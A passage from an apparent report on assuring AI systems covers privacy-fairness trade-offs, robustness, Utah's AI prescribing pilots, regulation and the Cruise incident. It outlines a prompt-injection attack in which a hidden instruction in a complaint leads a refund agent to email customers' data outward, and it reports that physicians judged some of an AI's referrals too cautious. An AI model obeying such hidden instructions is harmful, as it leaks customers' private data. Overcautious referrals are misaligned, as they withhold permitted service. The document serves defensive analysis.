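The network learned from 256 images at a time, of which only two or three were 8s. For the network to learn the digit, each of those few had to change it a lot. Private training shrinks such large changes, and the added noise then hides much of what remains. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern with darker-skinned faces and with tweets in African-American English. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a later experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on common classes and 68 on the rare one, although on other data the minority didn't always lose more.

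*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) found that groups for which a model was less accurate generally had weaker privacy protection too. In one test on photographs of faces, the average ε (higher means weaker protection) was 35% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. A system could therefore look good on average for both privacy and accuracy while the same group did badly on both.

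Some researchers later suggested that the unfairness arose because engineers had reused settings suited to ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this on six datasets in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. With reused settings, private training widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the six. Choosing settings specifically for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the harm completely on only one. Trying out many settings on private data also leaks a little information about that data, so even this partial improvement in fairness weakens privacy slightly.

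Demelius and colleagues also found that the effect of private training on fairness depended on how they measured fairness. When the model predicted whether people had jobs, private training left the accuracy gap between people with and without vision difficulties unchanged. But it widened the gap in how well the model ranked people within each group, which a certifier who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

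Those networks were small. Larger models that have already learned from public data can do better. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes a model trained first on millions of ordinary pictures and then on private chest X-rays. On a standard measure of how well it detected medical findings, the model scored 89.24% with privacy protection and 89.97% without. Differences in performance between patients of different ages, sexes and races were no larger with the protection. A hospital could reasonably accept the slightly lower score, though the privacy guarantee covers only the X-rays and not the earlier pictures.

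The recent evidence for language models is less encouraging. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. When researchers trained it further with strong privacy (ε of 3), its accuracy fell from 90% to 75% at sorting news articles, and from 80% to 46% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would get about 33%. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered only about two percentage points on each test.

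Ramesh and colleagues found that private training didn't noticeably damage what a model had already learned from public text, but it made new facts hard to learn. In one experiment, they tried to teach invented facts to GPT-2, an old model. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. If the refund firm privately trained its agent on past customer conversations, the agent would probably still write fluent English but might get the shop's unusual rules wrong. If the agent could consult the written refund policy, it wouldn't need to learn those rules in training.

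The effect on fairness is less clear. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma with ordinary Gemma models. In one test, the models scored pairs of sentences about jobs that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female. Gemma 3 scored the stereotyped sentence higher 59% of the time, while VaultGemma was almost exactly neutral at 50%. The results varied when the models wrote their own text. On one set of prompts, the difference in tone between texts about men and women averaged 2.6 percentage points for VaultGemma and 6.5 for Gemma 3. On another set, it was 2.2 for VaultGemma and 0.4 for Gemma 3.

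This evidence doesn't establish whether language models trained with privacy protections are less accurate for minorities. Tenorio and colleagues compared error rates by race when the models predicted incomes and repeat offending, but the models were often little better than guessing, so the comparison was uninformative. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind most business agents. A firm that trains a larger model with privacy protections would have to run its own tests of accuracy for each group.

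### Accurate, or hard to fool?

Robustness can also conflict with accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. The ordinary network was right 92.2% of the time, but an attacker could make it wrong every time by changing each picture very slightly. A network trained on altered pictures was right 41.9% of the time under the same attack, but only 79.6% of the time without it.

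Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some tasks no training method can avoid the conflict. To apply their argument to the refund agent, suppose it has two kinds of clue to whether a claim is honest. The courier's delivery record is right 95% of the time, and a fraudster can't alter it. The wording of the message contains many weak clues that together are almost always right, but a fraudster can imitate honest wording or make an honest customer's message look false.

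1. The two kinds of clue disagree in about 5% of ordinary cases, when the delivery record is wrong.
2. An agent that is right 99% of the time can make mistakes in at most 1% of cases. It can therefore follow the delivery record in at most a fifth of those disagreements, and must follow the wording in the rest.
3. An attacker now reverses the clues in the wording. In the 95% of cases where the delivery record is right, the agent sees the same kind of disagreement as before.
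4. It again follows the record at most a fifth of the time, so it is right in at most 19% of cases.

An agent that used only the delivery record would be right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. If the reliable clue is right with probability *p*, an agent with an ordinary error rate of *δ* has an accuracy under attack of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*). As ordinary accuracy approaches 100%, accuracy under attack falls to zero.

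The proof covers only tasks with this structure, and robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a survey of such conflicts, reports that training on attacks can raise accuracy when there is little training data and tends to lower it when there is a lot. The survey also found that robustness to wrongly labelled training examples usually goes together with accuracy. A report that calls a system robust therefore has to specify what it is robust against.

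More accuracy can even make a fragile system perform worse under a disturbance, according to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026). Suppose a disturbance reverses 60% of a model's yes-or-no answers, whether they were right or wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time will then be right 42% of the time. A model that was right 99% of the time will be right only about 40% of the time, because it had fewer wrong answers for the disturbance to correct.

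*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the conflict as still common and proposes training models to rely on causes instead of correlations. For example, a parcel's failure to arrive is a reason to pay a refund, while polite wording only happens to go with honest claims. An agent that relied on whether the parcel arrived would cope better when fraudsters learned to be polite. It would still lose some accuracy on today's honest customers, so the proposal gives engineers a good reason to accept the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

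Explanations can conflict with privacy. If an insurer's AI agent tells a customer that it refused her claim because it resembled three false claims from her street, it explains the decision well but reveals something about her neighbours. Saying only that the claim looked unusual would protect them but give her nothing to challenge. NIST mentions a possible conflict between interpretability and privacy but doesn't estimate its size. The insurer could reduce the conflict by showing the full reasons only to an auditor, though that wouldn't help the customer.

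### Three harmless abilities and one leak

A system can also do harm when no characteristic has got worse and every part works as its designers intended, because of what the parts can do together.

The refund agent reads messages from strangers, sees private order records and sends messages out. A tester might reasonably approve each ability. An agent that reads strangers' messages but has no private data has nothing to leak. If it sees private data but never reads a stranger's words, no stranger can instruct it. If it can't send anything out, the data stays inside. With all three abilities, the agent is open to this attack:

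1. A stranger sends a complaint containing a hidden instruction to collect recent customers' names and addresses and email them to an outside account.
2. The agent reads the complaint, as it should, but mistakes the hidden instruction for part of its job.
3. It looks up the orders with its own valid login.
4. It sends the email.

Checking the login wouldn't stop this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is permitted to do there.

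The "rule of two" that underwriters may ask about is meant to break this chain by allowing an agent only two of the three abilities, and it treats payments like outgoing messages. It comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which drew on earlier work by the programmer Simon Willison and the developers of the Chromium browser. Meta applies the limit to each session separately and intends it to last until researchers can reliably detect hidden instructions. If a task needs all three abilities, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does.

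The shop has three ways to follow the rule, each with a drawback:

| Ability the agent gives up | How it would work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' words | Customers pick a reason from a fixed list | They can't explain an unusual problem |
| Seeing private data | The agent answers general questions about refunds | Staff must look up every order |
| Acting or sending messages alone | The agent drafts, and an employee approves | Wages, and an employee who may stop reading |

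The firm could also split the work between two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the complaint and fills in a form that accepts only an order number, a reason from a list and an amount. In the second, it sees the form and the order but never the complaint. If ordinary software rejects anything else in the form, a hidden instruction in the complaint can't reach the second session, though a customer could still lie about a parcel.

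Meta doesn't claim that the rule makes an agent safe. The rule doesn't prevent honest mistakes or less serious attacks, and people may approve a warning without reading it.

Testers can also miss a violation by checking one agent at a time. Suppose one agent reads complaints and writes notes on the order records, but can't send anything out. Another reads the order records and emails suppliers, but never sees a customer's message. Each appears to follow the rule, yet an instruction hidden in a complaint could reach the second agent through the notes. The shop has to apply the rule to everything the agents can pass to one another.

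### Fair parts, unfair system

Fairness can also disappear when engineers combine systems. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) count a system as fair if people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. In their main example, an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for the only advert space on a web page.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advert half the time. The grocer bids for Anna 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because she buys far more groceries online. Each advertiser is treating them fairly for its own purposes. But the grocer pays more and wins whenever both bid, so the job advert appears only when the employer bids and the grocer doesn't:

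- Anna sees the job advert (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 10% of the time.
- Ben sees it (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

Ben is four times as likely as Anna to learn about the job, although nobody discriminated against her as a job applicant. Dwork and Ilvento proved that changing the rule for choosing the winner can't solve the problem in general, because for any such rule and any two nontrivial tasks, some advertisers are fair separately but unfair together. They also cite research finding that real job adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed harder for some groups.

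Their remedy is to choose the advertiser at random before looking at who is visiting, and then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advert. With a fair coin, Anna and Ben would each see the job advert 25% of the time. The website would lose money, because it would sometimes turn away the higher bidder or leave the space empty.

Dwork and Ilvento also showed that carefully combining components that look unfair can produce a fair system. A certifier who tests only the separate parts can therefore approve an unfair system or reject a fair one. The certifier should instead start with the outcome that matters to people, such as whether equally qualified people hear about the job, and test the whole system for it.

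### Same scores, opposite verdicts

Even a complete set of tests on the whole system won't determine whether it is good enough. NIST says analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. That choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to make it openly and give their reasons. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them, but it sets no minimum scores and no general order of importance. It also expects a system's designers and users to see the characteristics differently.

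Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents and needs a certifier's approval. All the scores are out of 100:

| Characteristic | Agent A | Agent B | Shop's minimum | Certifier's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94 | 92 | 90 | 85 |
| Security | 88 | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| Privacy | 72 | 86 | 60 | 85 |
| Fairness | 86 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 85 | 85 | | |

The shop and the certifier agree on every measurement, but the shop would accept Agent A and the certifier would reject it because its privacy score is below the certifier's minimum. Their minimums for accuracy and fairness also differ, but only the difference over privacy changes the verdict. Both would accept Agent B.

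The two agents have the same average, so the average doesn't show this. It can also rise when the wrong problem is fixed. If the makers of Agent A raised its accuracy to 100, its average would rise to 86.5, above Agent B's, but the certifier would still have to reject it. Giving privacy more weight would make it harder for other scores to compensate for a low privacy score, but they still could.

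*Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) considers both ways of presenting such results. A single number makes comparison easy, while a list with one number per characteristic gives the reader more information. Consumer magazines often print both, so readers can adjust the overall mark to their own needs. This works well for choosing a washing machine, where a quiet motor can make up for a small drum, but badly when the law sets a minimum for one characteristic.

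A weighted total makes more sense for an insurer. If the insurer can estimate what each weakness will cost in claims, it can add the costs and charge for the total. It would still need a minimum standard for any characteristic whose failure could cause a loss too large to cover.

The scores are also less exact than they look. Fettweis and colleagues point out that most characteristics have no generally accepted measure and that privacy alone has several aspects. A privacy score of 72 might combine a strong guarantee about training data with a weak control on outgoing email. Each party should ask to see what went into a score before comparing it with its own minimum.

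### One case for the whole system

If separate reports miss conflicts and harmful combinations, the firm could write one assurance case for the whole agent. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) proposes this for systems such as automated vehicles and robots. It treats safety, security, privacy and other characteristics as properties that emerge from the whole design and that engineers can't add as separate components. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that some characteristics don't depend on the AI alone.

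Under Putzer and Wozniak's approach, engineers analyse the dangers to all the characteristics together, choose measures against them, build those measures in and keep evidence at every stage. Where two characteristics conflict, as security and usability often do, the engineers have to strike a balance deliberately. For the refund agent, a combined case would need some things that seven separate reports could leave out:

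- the exact version of the agent and the language model to which all the evidence applies;
- the operating conditions that all the tests have in common;
- each trade-off the firm made, who lost by it and why the firm accepted that;
- claims about combinations, such as "no stranger's message can cause one customer's data to reach another person".

The claim about the stranger's message involves security, privacy and the agent's permissions. Three specialists could each write a good report and leave that claim to the other two.

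One objection is that such a case would be too large for anyone to check. A safety case for air traffic control can already exceed 500 pages, and that covers mainly one characteristic. The number of combinations also grows quickly. An agent with 10 abilities has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while one with 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Checking only the pairs isn't enough, because the leak needed three abilities that were harmless in any pair.

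Every extra claim also adds a doubt to the case. Suppose the firm adds a claim for each of the 21 pairs among NIST's seven characteristics and is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 81% sure that all 21 are true. Those doubts existed before anyone wrote them down, so the longer case doesn't make the agent any worse. But a manager who compares that case with seven reports that each express high confidence may prefer the reports.

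The objection is convincing against a single huge document that one person must read in full, but weaker against a short main argument that links separate cases. Security specialists could check the security evidence and privacy specialists the privacy evidence, while one reviewer checked that they had examined the same version, made compatible assumptions and covered the dangerous combinations. The system's design can also reduce that reviewer's work. If the agent can email only the customer who placed the order, the reviewer can rule out email leaks to outsiders without listing every way a stranger might word the request.

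Putzer and Wozniak offer a framework rather than an experiment, so it is unclear how many more faults reviewers would find this way. A small firm could test this cheaply by giving one group of reviewers the separate reports and another the combined case, with the same few faults planted in both.

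## How is trust kept up once the system is in use?

An assurance case covers one version of a system under stated conditions. Once the refund agent is in use, its language model, its customers and the staff who check it can all change, and the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

### What makes evidence lapse

| Change | Example | Who notices first | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fraudsters learn new wording, or a hospital buys a different scanner | The operator's staff, who see the odd cases | The engineer, and the certifier if its approval named the old conditions |
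| Use | The shop starts selling in euros | The operator, which makes the decision | The engineer and the insurer, before the new use begins |
| Retraining | The firm trains its agent on last year's claims | The engineer | The operator, and the certifier if its approval didn't allow for the change |
| A supplier's silent update | The model company replaces the language model overnight | The supplier | The firm that builds on the model, which must tell its operators |
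| Habit | An employee stops reading the refunds he approves | His managers, if they check the logs | The engineer and the insurer, if either counts on his checks |

A new use is the easiest of these to catch because somebody has to choose it, but people can still start one without meaning to. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a tool approved for one job is gradually used for others.

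If the model company doesn't announce an update, the small firm has to detect it, perhaps by running the same 500 test claims every night. If an update cut accuracy from 95% to 90%, the number of mistakes would rise from about 25 to about 50, and the firm would almost certainly notice. But if an update made the agent fall for a fraudster's trick once in 10,000 conversations instead of once in a million, each nightly test would have only a 5% chance of catching the problem.

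An insurer may spot such a problem before any single shop does. In the earlier premium example, each shop made about 20 claims a year. If an update doubled that rate, a shop would expect 0.8 claims in the first week instead of 0.4, too small a change to notice. An insurer with 1,000 such shops would expect about 770 claims that week instead of the usual 385, which chance rarely shifts by more than 40. The insurer could trace the cause only if it knew which model each shop used and the shops reported their losses promptly.

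### How early use can support wider use

An operator that first uses a system on a small scale can use the system's early record to justify wider use. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* presents this argument for aircraft, using a theory from Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood and colleagues at City, University of London. Tests cover only about 100,000 of the billion hours that all the aircraft of one type may fly, so engineers also need some confidence beforehand that a new system has no serious fault.

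Call that confidence *p*. If the system does have a serious fault, let *f* be the chance that it fails in any one use. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that the system has no fault. The second is the chance that it has a fault but the fault causes no failure in *n* uses.

Now suppose the system has already come through *r* uses. To find the chance that it gets through *m* more, divide the chance of surviving all *r* + *m* uses by the chance of surviving the first *r*:

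[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^(*r*+*m*)] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)^*r*]

Nobody knows *f*, but the engineers can assume whichever value gives the worst answer. If *p* = 0.9 and the coming period is as long as the record (*m* = *r*), the expression becomes (0.9 + 0.1*x*²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*x*), where *x* = (1 − *f*)^*r* is the chance that a faulty system would have produced this clean record. Its lowest value is 97.4%, when *x* is about 0.49. The minimum falls there because a worse fault would probably have shown up already, and a milder one would probably stay hidden in the next period too. If the record is only a tenth as long as the coming period, *x*² becomes *x*^11 and the lowest value is 92.7%.

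The same calculation for other levels of prior confidence gives these minimum chances of getting through the coming period:

| Prior confidence that there is no serious fault | No record | Record a tenth as long | Record as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 92.7% | 97.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Prior confidence matters more here than the operating record. Engineers who are 90% sure of a new system can promise more about the coming period than engineers who started out 50% sure of theirs and have since seen it run without failure for an equal length of time.

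A new type of aircraft enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests can justify confidence in the first six months of service. Those six months then justify confidence in the next six, when more planes are flying. If total flying time doubles at each step, 14 steps take it from 100,000 hours to more than a billion. The chance of completing all 14 steps never falls below the original 90% chance that the system has no serious fault, because a system without one would get through every step without a failure. If a failure occurs, the airlines have to ground the fleet until engineers fix the fault, as happened with the Boeing 787.

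The formula uses the same *f* for the past and the future, so it works only while the system and its conditions stay the same. An update can introduce a fault that the old version didn't have. For that fault *r* is zero, however long the old version ran, and the engineers can rely only on their confidence in the update itself. If the small firm updates its agent every month and is 98% sure each time that it has added no serious fault, it can be only 78% sure that none of the year's updates added one, assuming its doubts about each update are independent.

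A change in conditions can invalidate the inference even if the software stays the same. If the shop's payment system ignores currencies, that fault has an *f* of zero while every price is in dollars. A million correct refunds in dollars would be no evidence about the fault, and it could cause a wrong payment on the first day the shop sells in euros.

For machine learning, 90% confidence is also hard to justify, because engineers can't check a trained network against requirements the way they check ordinary software. Rushby suggests seeking that confidence in a simple safety monitor instead, like the guards described earlier.

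### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying staged use on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with the agency that regulates the field, can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with extensions. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health start using AI to diagnose mild acne in adults and issue the first prescription. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. If a patient is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne, fixed rules block them or refer them to a human.

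Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describe three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every one afterwards, at least weekly.
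3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the AI passed to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs from some other accounts in mentioning one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

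An older pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers only renewals of existing prescriptions, for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients and to review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000. Physicians then check 5–10% each month. But 250 renewals across 190 drugs is an average of little more than one each, so some drugs could have reached the second stage untested. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage.

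Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one physician approved in 97% of cases. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95% target. Renewals that the first physician approved were not reviewed again, so the second review could only raise the score. Doctronic's original agreement lists the agreement rate among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a later pilot by Legion Health needs more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine.

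The AI passed the other 28% of requests to physicians instead of recommending renewal, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would be a reasonable improvement, but the tuned system would approve cases that the tested one had passed to physicians, so the tested system's record of good approvals wouldn't cover them. Doctronic's review stages are measured in patients or prescriptions, and the agreement doesn't restart the count when the company changes the software.

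Physicians also resisted the pilot. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement late and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied a day later that a physician was still reviewing every refill. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

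### What can 100 or 500 patients show?

Suppose the reviewing physicians find no dangerous prescriptions in Nolla's first two stages. By the rule of three, the record would support these conclusions:

| Patients with no dangerous prescription | Highest plausible rate of dangerous prescriptions | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 500 would do this well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 82% |
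| 500 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two stages) | 0.24% | 8% |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. The agreement rate is imprecise too. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. With 475 of 500, the range narrows to about 93% to 97%. Every disagreement also lowers the agreement rate by the same amount, whether the physician would have preferred a slightly stronger cream or had spotted a dangerous allergy.

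These numbers protect small groups of patients much less. Redness shows less clearly in photographs of dark skin. If a tenth of the patients have dark skin, the first stage includes about ten of them. Ten correct prescriptions would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in that group.

The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is even weaker evidence, because two physicians could stop a bad prescription before it reached a patient. It mostly shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together. The AI starts working without that protection at the 101st patient.

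The theory Rushby presents makes the stages look more sensible. If the state was already 90% sure that the AI had no serious fault, 100 clean cases would give at least a 94.5% chance that the next 400 would also be clean, and 500 would give at least a 92.7% chance for the next 5,000. The list of low-risk treatments and the fixed rules could justify high prior confidence, because they limit the harm a bad judgement can do. A clean record of 500 patients would be a poor reason to let the same AI prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects and that the pilot excludes.

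Sampling in the third stage can miss rare errors for months. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are dangerous, a 10% sample will miss all five in 59% of months. Even over three months, the chance that the physicians will see none of the 15 dangerous prescriptions is about 21%. The state therefore also relies on patients and pharmacists to report problems.

### Who pays if the AI prescribes badly?

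Utah's FAQ states that before companies enrol a patient, they must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI or insure themselves. It gives no minimum amount. A company that insures itself pays claims from its own money, so an injured patient may go uncompensated if the company is a start-up that has run out of funds. The 2025 Doctronic agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources and to cover any losses to the state agencies involved, but has no insurance clause. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it carries a malpractice policy covering the AI itself.

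It is less clear when such a policy would have to pay. A licensed physician's name is on every prescription, and physicians are normally responsible for what they sign. Mello says courts haven't yet settled whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility. The state agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's renewals, but patients can still sue. A physician's insurer and the company's insurer might each argue that the other should pay.

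The pilot does little to help an insurer set a premium. Suppose a dangerous prescription leads to an average claim of $50,000. After 500 cases with no dangerous prescriptions, the insurer still couldn't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would mean an expected cost of $300 per patient. Nolla's introductory price is $4.99 a month, about $60 a year. An insurer that charges an affordable premium must therefore be relying on the decades of clinical evidence about acne creams.

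### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before the pilot began.

For medical software that the FDA does regulate, a company normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is a poor fit for machine learning, which companies may want to retrain several times a year. Since 2022, American law has let a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan has three parts:

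- the specific changes the company intends to make;
- how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results an update must achieve;
- the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control those risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A maker of mammography software could get advance approval to retrain it for a new make of scanner, as long as the retrained version still caught at least 88% of cancers in a fresh set of images. The maker would need a new review to apply the software to lung scans, because that is a different use.

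A pass mark becomes less reliable when a company can make many attempts at the test. Suppose a slightly too weak retrained version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company trains and tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new test images for each one.

A similar rule for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act will apply when the postponed duties begin. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance in its technical file don't count. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

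A company that retrains its recruitment software every quarter, within limits set out in the file, wouldn't need a new assessment, but it probably would if it began using the software to choose whom to promote. If the supplier of the underlying model replaces it without warning, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the software still meets the Act's requirements, which the company can't know until it has tested the software again.

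The two systems differ most in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews an American company's plan before the product goes on sale. In Europe, most companies with stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, so they decide whether their own plans for changes are good enough.

### Is a retrained system still the one that was approved?

Philosophers have long debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, a problem known as the Ship of Theseus. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes an answer to the similar problem for AI. Two systems count as the same if they perform the same technical function, have the same commitments, and keep to those commitments at compatible levels, even if their parts differ. A commitment might be to stay above 90% accuracy, or to keep the false-positive rate at or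 below 7.5% for every demographic group.

In Ferrario's simplest example, accuracy is the only commitment. A system is at the top level if it is right at least 90% of the time, at the middle level from 70% to 90%, and at the bottom level below that. If retraining raised a refund agent's accuracy from 91% to 94%, the agent would stay at the top level and remain the same system, even with an entirely new model. If fraudsters' new tactics cut its accuracy from 91% to 85%, it would drop to the middle level and might no longer count as the system that was approved, even though nobody had changed its code.

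Certifiers care whether a system still meets the standard. A rule based on version numbers would make them reassess a system after a harmless correction but let them ignore a serious decline in a system nobody had updated.

The account works less well for operators. Two models that are each right 92% of the time could make their mistakes on completely different claims, and so disagree on 16% of them. An employee who has learned to check the old model's decisions on bundles might find that the new one handles bundles well but gets late parcels wrong. For the account to match what he means by "the same system", the commitments would have to include accuracy on each kind of claim. Ferrario accepts that the right commitments depend on the setting, so an updated model could still count as the system a certifier approved but not as the one an insurer priced.

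A system's operating record doesn't carry over to a retrained version, even if the two perform the same in tests. A test that can tell 90% accuracy from 94% can't find a new fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. It may therefore be reasonable to keep the retrained system's approval while engineers restart their count of fault-free uses from zero.

### Who must report an incident?

Legal duties to report cover some of the systems discussed here, with very different deadlines:

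| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's acne pilot | The company to state regulators | 24 hours for a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer to the FDA | 30 days for a death or serious injury; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm |
| US medical devices | A hospital to the manufacturer, and to the FDA as well if a patient died | 10 working days |
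| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | The provider to the national authority | Generally 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

In Utah, a report of this kind also stops the AI from prescribing on its own, and physicians go back to approving everything. Under the EU rules, an operator that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. No comparable duty applies to an ordinary wrong refund, so the shop's contract should state who must tell whom. The shop's insurance policy will probably require prompt notice of a loss, and the shop could lose its cover if it reports late.

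The deadlines generally start only when somebody learns of the problem and links it to the system. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream may stop using it and tell nobody. A hospital may record a missed cancer without noting that the radiologist had relied on software. Doctronic must therefore tell patients, before the AI handles their request, that they can complain directly to the state, so that the regulator can learn of problems without relying on the company.

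## What happens when the parties' interests conflict?

Patients in Utah can complain directly to the state because a company may lose money by reporting its own failures. In a conflict of interest like this, one party gains if another knows less or judges badly, so it has a reason to hold back the evidence that would settle the matter. This differs from an honest disagreement over how much proof is enough. The shop and the certifier that set different minimum scores for privacy could see all of each other's evidence and still disagree. They can argue about the standard or leave the choice to the law.

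One way to judge a party's position is to ask whether it would take the same position if it had nothing to gain. An actuary who wants more claims data before lowering a premium might want the same data if she worked for a university. A firm that hides its failed tests from an auditor would probably show them if the verdict didn't affect sales. Motives are often mixed, though, and a party with a conflict of interest may still behave well.

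| Who has the conflict | What it can gain | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer with secrets | It keeps its methods from competitors and its failures from customers | The certifier, which has to judge on part of the evidence |
| A certifier paid by the applicant | It keeps the applicant's business | People who rely on the verdict |
| An operator | It gets more work out of a system by using it outside its approved conditions | People nearby, and the insurer |
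| An insurer | It avoids a payout by finding a lapsed certificate or a wrong answer | The operator, and anyone who was hurt |
| An engineer or operator that logs incidents | It gives less help to people who sue if it records less | Everyone who could have learned from the incident |

### What Cruise left out

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), the car didn't detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise could fairly blame the other driver for the first impact, but not for the dragging.

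Cruise's staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued the company's permits, said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play it all but that poor internet connections had spoiled some of the showings. The staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and hadn't mentioned it themselves. Cruise also left the dragging out of its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

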